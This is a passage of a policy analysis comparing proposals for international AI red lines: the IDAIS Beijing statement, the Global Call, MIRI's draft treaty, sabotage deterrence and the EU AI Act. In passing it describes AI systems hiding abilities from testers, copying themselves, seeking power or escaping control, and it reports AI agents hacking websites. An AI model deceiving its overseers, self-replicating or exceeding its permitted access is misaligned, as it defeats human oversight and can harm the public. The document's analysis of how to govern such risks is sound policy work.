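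However, a signature reveals little about which red lines the signatory would accept. A former president may have surveillance in mind, while a computer scientist may be thinking of self-replicating software. A government could likewise praise red lines in general but support only those that ban things it never wanted to do. The organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, and present this as a reason to think them feasible. But states may find it easiest to agree on lines that would not restrain any of them.

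### The Beijing statement

The scientists in Beijing did choose their lines. Their meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and its 24 signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and British government officials, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*. The IDAIS statement would forbid AI systems to:

- copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance
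- act to increase their own power unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross one of the other lines

The ban on deception would protect the tests that the other bans depend on, since a model that can hide an ability from testers can pass any of them. The ban on self-improvement also covers AI that creates new systems at least as capable as itself, so its scope depends largely on how much human "assistance" a developer has to provide when AI does part of the research.

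The scientists wanted governments to begin immediately with national registration of AI models and training runs above a certain size or level of ability. Regulators would then know what developers were building and could stop the distribution of dangerous models. Each country would align its rules with a global standard, and any country that failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would also have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, repeats the demand that developers satisfy their national authorities and adds that states will eventually have to go further.

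Denying market access is a sensible penalty for companies that sell abroad. It gives a government a reason to regulate its own industry, and it doesn't require anyone to punish a state directly. But it would do little to deter a military laboratory or a company that keeps its best model for internal use. It would also be much less effective against the United States and China, whose developers have large markets at home. The scientists expected the penalty to effectively prevent both the development and deployment of forbidden systems, which seems too optimistic about development.

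### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. Under Article I of their proposed treaty, each state promises not to build superintelligence, to stop anyone on its territory from building it, and not to obstruct reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so Scher and colleagues include a presumption that any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An inspector would then only have to establish how much computing a developer used, not what the model could have done.

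Under Article III, the United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

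Article IV of the draft would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit. Because anyone can download some of them, the draft would also ban more than 10²³ calculations of further training on an existing model. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would have to disclose its code and training data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

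**Chips.** Under Articles V to VII, states would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors and sensors would monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster could not easily train a forbidden model. Owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing AI on them, but they would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately monitor. The technical body would track new chips from the factory.

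**Research.** Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. States would also have to prevent the funding, teaching and publication of any research that the technical body bans outright. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think that a limit on computing would fail without these restrictions. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁴ calculations to reach today would take 10²² in a little over four years, the most that a developer could use without permission.

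The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to define. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban but does not propose boundaries for it. The ban would also face legal challenges. The United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but its Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. Article IX would require each state to set up an agency to penalise forbidden research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

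Articles X to XII cover suspected violations, with responses ranging from a request for an explanation to the use of force. A state that suspects another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days or request an inspection. If the Council approved the inspection, the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities concerned, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

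These procedures would work much better against most countries than against the two leaders, the United States and China. The Council must reach consensus to inspect a suspected site and, it appears, to find that a country has broken the agreement. Either leader could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and, in the end, on threatening a nuclear-armed rival. Scher and colleagues provide for independent American and Chinese verification, which could reassure both sides while they comply, but it is much less clear what either could safely do if the other stopped complying.

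**States that stay out or leave.** Members could not normally sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to a country that refused to join, and that country would face the same threat of force if it tried to build superintelligence. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. START was considerably easier to leave. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), it had a fifteen-year term and allowed withdrawal on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened a country's supreme interests.

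Article XIV lets the Council amend the treaty without the consent of the other members. A country such as Brazil or France would therefore accept rules that the United States and China could later rewrite, and it could not leave and keep its computing power. Some governments might accept this in return for continued access to chips. Others would probably see the arrangement as two powers protecting their lead, although both would have to stop as well.

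Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest that the United States and China could start with a joint declaration against certain uses of AI, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Even the early steps would require the US government's support. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

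### How the three proposals compare

| Proposal | What it would ban | Whom it would bind | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Five dangerous abilities or behaviours of AI systems | Developers, through national law | National regulators, with an international audit that determines access to markets |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Uses and behaviours that governments have yet to choose | States that join and, through them, companies and users | National regulators, with an independent international body to check compliance |
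| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research that advances towards superintelligence | All members, with coercion of states that stay out | The United States and China, with sanctions and force in reserve |

The Beijing scientists and MIRI disagree less about the danger than about what anyone can measure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They would therefore limit computing power instead, and accept that this will stop many harmless projects. If they are right about prediction, a strict regulator could hardly approve any advanced model under the Beijing statement either, because no developer could prove in advance that a model would stay within the red lines. The result would be close to MIRI's halt. A lenient regulator would approve models based on tests that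 may miss dangerous abilities.

### Whether to wait for proof of harm

Opponents of early red lines can object that governments should not ban a technology before it has done demonstrable harm. Regulators usually learn from experience, and early fears are often wrong. OpenAI initially held back its full GPT-2 language model in 2019 because it feared misuse, and few people would now defend a worldwide ban on models that capable.

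Proponents reply that some harms leave no opportunity to learn. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, said at the launch of the Global Call that the aim was to prevent "large-scale, potentially irreversible risks before they happen", as quoted in holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). The organisers point to warning signs that fall short of harm. By 2025, leading companies rated their newest models' potential for biological misuse as medium to high. In an earlier forecast, experts thought AI might be able to replicate itself across the internet as early as late 2025, and their median estimate was 2027.

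Scher and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. If AI permanently disempowered humanity, nobody could correct the mistake, and developers might pass the point of no return without noticing because they cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Stopping also gets harder with time. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones, and by then there will be more chips in more places. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

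This is a good answer to anyone who insists on proof of harm for every red line. Proof of extinction would come too late, so governments have to rely on weaker evidence, such as test results and expert judgement. But irreversibility does not make a catastrophe likely. If a loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can seem to justify any measure to prevent it, and the same reasoning would support banning a great many technologies. The case for MIRI's treaty therefore depends on the risk being near 10 percent. The survey is a reason to take that figure seriously, but the respondents had no experience of superhuman AI to base their estimates on.

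The argument also supports only some of the proposed lines. Irreversibility matters much more for engineered pandemics and loss of control than for social scoring, which a government can abolish, or impersonation, since a court can compensate many victims even when the harm was serious. For several of the lines where irreversibility matters less, the evidence already exists, so governments don't need to act ahead of it. British and European regulators, for example, have opened investigations into AI products that generate sexualised images of children.

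A halt would also do harm that nobody could fully reverse. People may die of diseases that more capable AI would have helped to cure, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the powers they gain over chips and researchers. The halt might also outlast the danger. Under their draft, both the United States and China would have to agree to lift the limits, so either could keep them in place indefinitely. A fixed term like START's would force governments to reconsider, although it might also encourage them to prepare for a race as it ran out. Delay is still far easier to recover from than extinction, so caution is favoured if the risk of extinction is substantial.

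The argument about time is more persuasive than the argument for an immediate halt. Governments would need chip registers, trained inspectors and agreed tests to enforce a halt, and these take time to build. A government that thought the risk was well below 10 percent could still want them in case it changed its mind, since they would cost far less than a halt. This supports the Beijing scientists' call for registration and the early stages of MIRI's plan better than it supports a ban at 10²⁴ today. However, Scher and colleagues warn that limits on training would no longer be enough once AI can substantially automate AI development. The London participants observed that AI already helps to improve other AI, which suggests that governments may not have long to proceed in stages.

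## The view that global prohibitions on AI will not hold

Sceptics doubt that governments would accept limits like these, or keep to them for long, but they disagree about why. Chatham House considers binding agreement close to impossible under present conditions, although it wants governments to have red lines drafted and ready. The US government objects to global control in principle, while Russia and Pakistan object mostly to who would be in charge. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect treaties to fail unless they are backed by force, and propose that the great powers restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

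### Conflicting interests

Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept constraints from abroad, because it can regulate its AI companies at home whenever it chooses. China, it argues, cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both governments see a chance of building AI that would give them an advantage no rival could match, and both fear what would happen if the other built it first. In Chatham House's view, neither can trust the other to respect a limit on military capabilities.

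Most other governments want growth and access to the technology. Britain's government promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Many developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology and would rather secure chips and computing power than write strict rules. For governments like these, a red line might reduce investment now, while the protection it offers would depend mostly on what the United States and China do.

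Regulators also have much less money than the companies they would have to police. Chatham House cites a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026, and compares it with the €1 billion that the EU allocated to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. Regulators therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. Even well-funded inspectors would struggle if governments could not agree on what counts as evidence, because a state accused of cheating could dispute the finding.

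Chatham House concludes that rapid progress may become politically feasible only when the harm from inaction becomes too great, for example after AI failures freeze financial markets or a developer loses control of a system. A crisis forces governments to decide quickly and makes vetoes harder to sustain. Chatham House cites the nuclear treaties that followed Chernobyl and the stricter bank capital rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis. But the opportunity soon passes, and the disjointed response to COVID-19 shows the danger of improvising. Chatham House therefore wants governments to draft treaties with red lines in advance and to give their AI safety institutes formal powers to act in a crisis.

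One reply is that the race between the United States and China is partly an invention of the companies that benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to centralise the computing power that a state project to build such systems would need. American opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing nevertheless warned voters that it would let China take the lead. China's policies are useful evidence of its current priorities, but weaker evidence of what its government would do if superintelligence looked close. An exaggerated race can also become real if both governments act on it.

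Recent diplomacy is a better test. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

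The pledge shows that the rivals can agree on something about military AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they trust each other. Bessent described the agreement as covering "major" military operations, which could exclude most attacks by a single autonomous drone. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

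China may be more open to oversight than Chatham House suggests. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported in September that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. Other governments could find out whether that extends to inspectors inside a Chinese laboratory by proposing such inspections.

The claim about crises is also empirical, but Chatham House's case studies cannot settle it. They cover the financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19, which were all crises, so they cannot show whether governments would have agreed without one. The claim also needs a measure of how bad a crisis has to be. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories reported similar incidents.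 President Trump still opposed international regulation. If every incident that fails to produce a treaty is considered too small to count, no evidence could refute the claim.

### The American objection to global control

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejects all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" of AI. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he argued that broad overregulation stifles innovation, encourages centralisation, and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He wanted to rely instead on free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the sovereignty of nations, and dismissed concern about "so-called existential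 risk" as an obstacle to progress.

The administration has repeated this position since. In February 2026, Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, proposed "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative. Under this approach, free-market economies form partnerships and governments treat AI primarily as an opportunity, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but opposed "any form of globalist regulation", Hürriyet Daily News reports.

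The administration seems to object to institutions it does not control more than to shared limits. Trump gave the Shenzhen speech on the same day that his meeting with Xi produced the military pledge. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States wanted to make American AI a global gold standard. According to Transformer, Bessent has written that the real threat to AI safety would be letting any other nation set the global standard. This position leaves room for a red line that a few governments negotiate and check themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals under START without handing control to an international agency. It is a much greater obstacle to Chesterman's agency, or to anything that would apply to every state.

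The US position could change, since it is the policy of one administration, but for now it makes global agreement harder. Axios (2025) warned after the Security Council debate that the United States might not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster. If so, Chatham House's hope for a breakthrough after a crisis would depend on Washington reversing its position under pressure.

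**Abuse of power.** The worry about tyranny does not depend on American interests. An enforcement body strong enough to stop a determined violator could also use its powers for other ends. If it knew where every advanced chip was and could switch off the clusters, it could favour its leading members' companies or help a government silence its opponents. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some opponents of AI regulation fear that even export controls on chips could enable a one-world government.

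The risk of abuse depends on the red line. A treaty against social scoring would need reports, complaints and national courts, and it would take power away from governments. The fear of abuse is much better founded for MIRI's draft, because it would control chips and research. It is less convincing as an objection to an agency with a few thousand staff who can inspect a site but cannot punish anyone.

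Unregulated AI could also concentrate power. Yoshua Bengio told the same Security Council meeting that advanced AI could shift power to a few companies, countries or individuals. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, shared Kratsios's fear of this outcome but drew the opposite conclusion. He wanted global governance to limit the harm that could come from a few countries and companies holding such immense power.

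Researchers can study parts of this dispute by measuring whether computing power and the ability to train leading models are becoming more concentrated, and by examining how often existing inspectorates have exceeded their mandates. Nobody can observe in advance how a world AI authority would behave, so a cautious designer would limit what it learns as well as what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a developer's code on site and report only whether it complies. They call this idea speculative, but it might also ease China's objection to showing its models to outsiders.

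### Whether existing law is enough

Another objection is that new prohibitions are unnecessary because existing law covers the conduct they would ban. The Trump administration has come close to this view without defending it in detail. Kratsios told the Security Council that AI used for national security would meet the standards for privacy and civil liberties in American law. A year later, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). That department mostly enforces existing law. In the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), governments have a similar dispute over the laws of war.

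The argument is fairly strong for many red lines on uses of AI. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster clones a grandson's voice with AI or imitates it. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop biological weapons however they design them. A treaty that repeated such prohibitions for AI would take years to negotiate and might add little except publicity. It could even do harm if people concluded that anything it left out was allowed.

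The argument that existing laws are enough is much weaker for red lines on AI capabilities and development. Laws against murder do not stop a company from training a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Existing laws also tend to be written for human wrongdoers. When an AI agent breaks into a government website, a prosecutor may be unable to find anyone who intended the intrusion. A negligence lawsuit might still succeed and compensate the victim, but it would not necessarily stop the developer from releasing a similar agent.

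Lawyers could test this disagreement by listing, for each proposed red line, the laws that apply in the countries where developers work, and checking whether officials could act before harm occurs. They would probably find that existing laws cover fraud well but barely address self-replicating AI. That result would support a shorter list of red lines than the Global Call's ten.

Some governments also consider new rules premature. Russia's representative told the Security Council that it was too early to bring military AI to the Council because the specialised UN bodies on the subject had yet to agree on even basic terminology. Agreed definitions would help, but negotiators usually settle them by trying to draft a rule, and governments that dislike a prohibition can prolong the search for terminology indefinitely.

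### A regime with two tiers

Russia's representative also complained that Western states are over-represented on the Council and could use it to preserve their technological lead, leaving a small group of countries to decide which uses of AI are responsible. Khawaja Muhammad Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, warned that AI must not become "a tool of coercion or technological monopoly" and predicted that attempts to monopolise strategic advantage would fail. Unlike Pakistan, Russia has a veto on the Council and can use it to protect itself there.

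Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, told the meeting that Africa has 18 percent of the world's population but 1 percent of its data storage and processing capacity, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. A limit on training compute could make such a gap permanent. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep running models they had already trained, but a country without advanced models could not train its own. The Beijing scientists' proposal to deny market access to countries that fail an audit would also hurt countries with small home markets most.

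The best reply is that a development line would stop the leaders too. Without one, a country with little computing power is likely to fall further behind, and a foreign company's accident may still harm it. Many use-based lines would not create two tiers. For example, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would take nothing away from a country without nuclear weapons. Asif did not reject prohibitions. Pakistan wanted to prohibit AI applications that lack meaningful human control and to give the UN authority over the rules.

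The objection is therefore mainly about the treaty's terms, and governments could try to answer it by guaranteeing access to AI for medicine and science, or by giving every country an equal vote. Equal votes would make the treaty less attractive to the countries leading in AI, whose participation matters most. Nearly all states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which suggests that they will accept considerable inequality in return for security and technology. But the few that stayed out, including Pakistan, built nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could probably survive if most countries resented it, but not if a country with a large supply of chips refused to join.

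### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that armies want the same dangerous abilities that a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking. Like Wagman, they expect restraint to fail without verification, but they also think states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

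Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose one state is close to building superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this has little to gain from starting. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position and only need to recognise it, without lengthy treaty negotiations.

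Rivals would have several ways to respond, in rising order of severity:

- spying on developers' communications, devices and facilities
- secretly corrupting a training run or making its chips fail more often
- openly attacking a data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons
- bombing the data centre or the power plant
- threatening targets unrelated to AI, or wider hostilities

The theory depends on sabotage being much easier than defence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a data centre above ground cannot currently be protected from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Covert attacks would also be hard to identify, because training runs often go wrong without any sabotage.

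This last advantage for the saboteur is a problem for deterrence. Sabotage will not deter a government that mistakes it for a software fault, and a government may retaliate against an innocent rival if it mistakes a real fault for sabotage. Under nuclear deterrence, a government responds to a missile launch, which satellites can see, but under MAIM it has to judge when a rival's unfinished project has become intolerable, perhaps from a few intercepted messages.

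*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, especially if a catastrophe or a decisive advantage for one side looks imminent, but raises serious objections. Deterrence could escalate into war. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, a dangerously unstable situation. Deterrence is also more likely to slow AI development than to halt it permanently.

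History partly supports these doubts. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but the United States still thought it necessary to bomb the programme in 2025. Both cases involved a stronger state trying to stop a weaker one. Attacking an American or Chinese data centre would be considerably riskier for the attacker.

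Several of the theory's claims can be tested without a war. Security teams can measure how often they succeed in breaking into data centres, and engineers can estimate what it would cost to protect one. If MAIM already restrains the great powers, their governments should also be wary of announcing a bid for dominance. In the first line of its AI Action Plan, published four months after *Superintelligence Strategy*, the Trump administration described the United States as being in a race for global dominance in AI. That does not suggest a government that fears sabotage, but it is only weak evidence against the theory, since the administration seeks dominance mostly through widespread use of American technology.

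Deterrence also requires more agreement than the word suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make their possible responses clear to each other and to reach formal understandings against fortifying data centres, as the superpowers did for missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They also want inspections, to prevent attacks on data centres that only run chatbots, and suggest joint off-switches. Most importantly, each side has to know which AI projects the other will not tolerate. That amounts to a red line on development, even if no treaty states it. MAIM is therefore better understood as a way to enforce one red line between great powers than as a substitute for red lines.

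Deterrence would do little about the other red lines, and it would also divide countries into two tiers. It works only on governments that behave rationally and have something to lose, so Hendrycks and colleagues would deny advanced chips to terrorists and small pariah states through export licences, inspections and chips that stop working if moved to an unauthorised country. Countries that can neither build leading AI nor sabotage it would depend on the judgement of those that can.

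## The view that enforcement can be built from national laws and coalitions

Some supporters of red lines think a prohibition can hold across much of the world if enough governments enforce it at home, keep offending products out of their markets, and coordinate with other willing governments. They would rather do this than depend on a treaty or threats between rival states. This approach would leave gaps, but it does not require the consent of the United States or China, and European law already contains part of it.

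### A regime complex in place of a single agency

Klein and Patrick (2024) gave an early statement of this position in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders had called for an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick wrote, the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping international arrangements with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, funds, development banks, and coalitions of cities and companies.

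Klein and Patrick think this suits AI because governments must do several jobs at once, from understanding the science to regulating military use, and no single body would do them all well. Governments can also choose members to fit the problem, since a UN body can include everyone while a small group with shared values can move faster. They can begin with declarations and norms, because treaties will be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term.

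The drawbacks are considerable. With nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and governments become harder to hold accountable. A dissatisfied government can look for a more lenient forum or create a rival one. Klein and Patrick treat cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

How much the gaps matter depends on the red line. Social scoring in one country mainly harms its own citizens, and bans elsewhere still protect everyone else, but those bans may protect nobody if one country permits AI that copies itself without permission. A patchwork of bans therefore works much better for most red lines on use than for the ones on capabilities and development that the Beijing scientists and MIRI proposed.

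*The AI Governance Void* (2026), from the civil-society group Global Partners Digital, suggests that a coalition of willing "middle powers" could start with what is achievable within two years, such as clarifying red lines and standardising incident reports. The group's *Drawing the Line* (2026) adds that red lines would create no new obligations, because human rights law already requires states to restrict practices that they cannot show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. If that is right, governments could enforce some red lines without negotiating new rules. The argument is fairly strong for mass surveillance and social scoring, but weaker for self-copying software, which human rights law was not written to address. Relying on human rights law would also let governments argue in each case that a practice is necessary, which a red line is supposed to rule out.

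### What the European Union prohibits

The main test of this position is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as the first law in the world to draw such lines. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited companies and public bodies from selling or using AI in the EU for a short list of practices, including:

- manipulating people subliminally or exploiting their vulnerabilities
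- social scoring
- predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by traits such as political opinion on the basis of biometric data
- identifying people remotely in public places in real time, for the police

Several of these bans have exceptions. Klein and Patrick point out that the police can still use biometric identification for a narrow list of crimes. The Act also excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, so an intelligence service could run a scoring system without breaching it. These exceptions are a serious weakness because police forces and intelligence services are among the most likely users of mass surveillance. Schwab and colleagues found that 28 of the 29 EU prohibitions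 in their study use plainly prohibitory language such as "shall not", but that about 90 percent apply only under certain conditions, so few of them are red lines in the strict sense.

Even the firm bans need interpretation. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Article 5 requires case-by-case assessment and that the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding.

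The EU has already extended its list of banned AI practices once. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the list. One suggested banning AI intended to create or spread malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk adequately. Then AI systems that "undress" people in photographs spread widely. National governments, acting through the EU Council, proposed a ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed one separately, although the Commission's original proposal had not included one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment became law in July, and since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable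 people without their consent.

The ban took nine months to go from proposal to being in force, which is very fast compared with treaties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the same amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Prohibitions on conduct that nearly everyone condemns were evidently easier to agree on than detailed duties for ordinary products.

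Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company breaches the new ban by selling a system intended to make such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A user breaches it only by making the images on purpose. The regulation explicitly leaves developers free to build the technical ability, so the ban is still a use-based line. But a regulator can test the product before anyone complains, which removes one of the usual disadvantages of banning a use.

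### Who enforces the European bans

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is whichever is lower, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days.

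National authorities handle most cases, and a single country may have several, each responsible for different bans. The Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would therefore usually handle a leading developer's own chatbot, while a national regulator would handle an employer that monitors its staff's emotions. National authorities are also responsible for systems that police forces and border agencies provide themselves.

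The AI Office has strong powers over the companies it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The Office can also order a company to give it access to an AI system, and recover its enforcement costs from companies that broke the rules. Recovering costs slightly eases the shortage of money that Chatham House described. No global AI agency is likely to get similar powers soon. The EU could create these powers because its members already share a legislature and a court, which a looser coalition would not have.

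The powers are still largely untested. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5 about a year after the bans began to apply. The Forum dates the start of enforcement to August 2025, whereas the European Commission gives 2 August 2026 and reported in May that countries were still designating their authorities. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Commission's own powers, including those over prohibited practices, date from August 2026. Four months is a short time for a case, because the AI Office must open an investigation and send the company its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

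Older laws have filled some of the gap. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that data-protection authorities had already acted against some of the same practices under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Help Net Security reports that in January 2026 the Commission used another digital law to open a formal investigation into risks from generative AI. Supporters of overlapping laws would predict this, although the overlap also means that a company may face several regulators with different priorities. According to Schwab and colleagues, the critic Anton Leicht considers enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile, a view that a large fine on an American company would test.

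### What twenty governments have prohibited

A coalition would have little to combine if only the EU had such laws. Schwab and colleagues examined to what extent other jurisdictions have them, and whether an international agreement could build on those laws.

The researchers chose jurisdictions that matter as markets or regional rule-makers but host no company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. France and Canada qualified because the estimates for their best-known developers, Mistral and Cohere, fall below that figure. The sample also includes Japan, India, the United Kingdom, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, among others, and counts the EU itself as the twentieth jurisdiction. The researchers wanted a spread of regions, but their choice was partly limited by the languages they could read. Their percentages therefore can't be generalized to the rest of the world.

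In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official sources and found 101 relevant laws, bills, guidelines and strategies. They recorded each provision's legal force, whom it binds, what it targets, and whether it names a way to detect breaches. They used a language model to propose many of the entries, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

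Most of the 127 prohibitions in the study forbid a use, and these are more often binding than prohibitions on capabilities. About half of the prohibitions on uses name a means of detection, compared with two fifths of those on capabilities. Binding law is concentrated in a few places. Across all the subjects the study covered, the EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85 binding provisions, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none.

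The match with the international debate is poor. Only 43 percent of the prohibitions fall within the six domains on which the Global Call's organisers report convergence. The proportion rises to 54 percent for the broader list from The Future Society's London workshop, mostly because that list includes human rights. Where governments do address the gravest risks, they do it in incompatible ways. On loss of control:

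- the United Arab Emirates has ethical principles against AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people
- the Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and about kill switches
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions
- the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances

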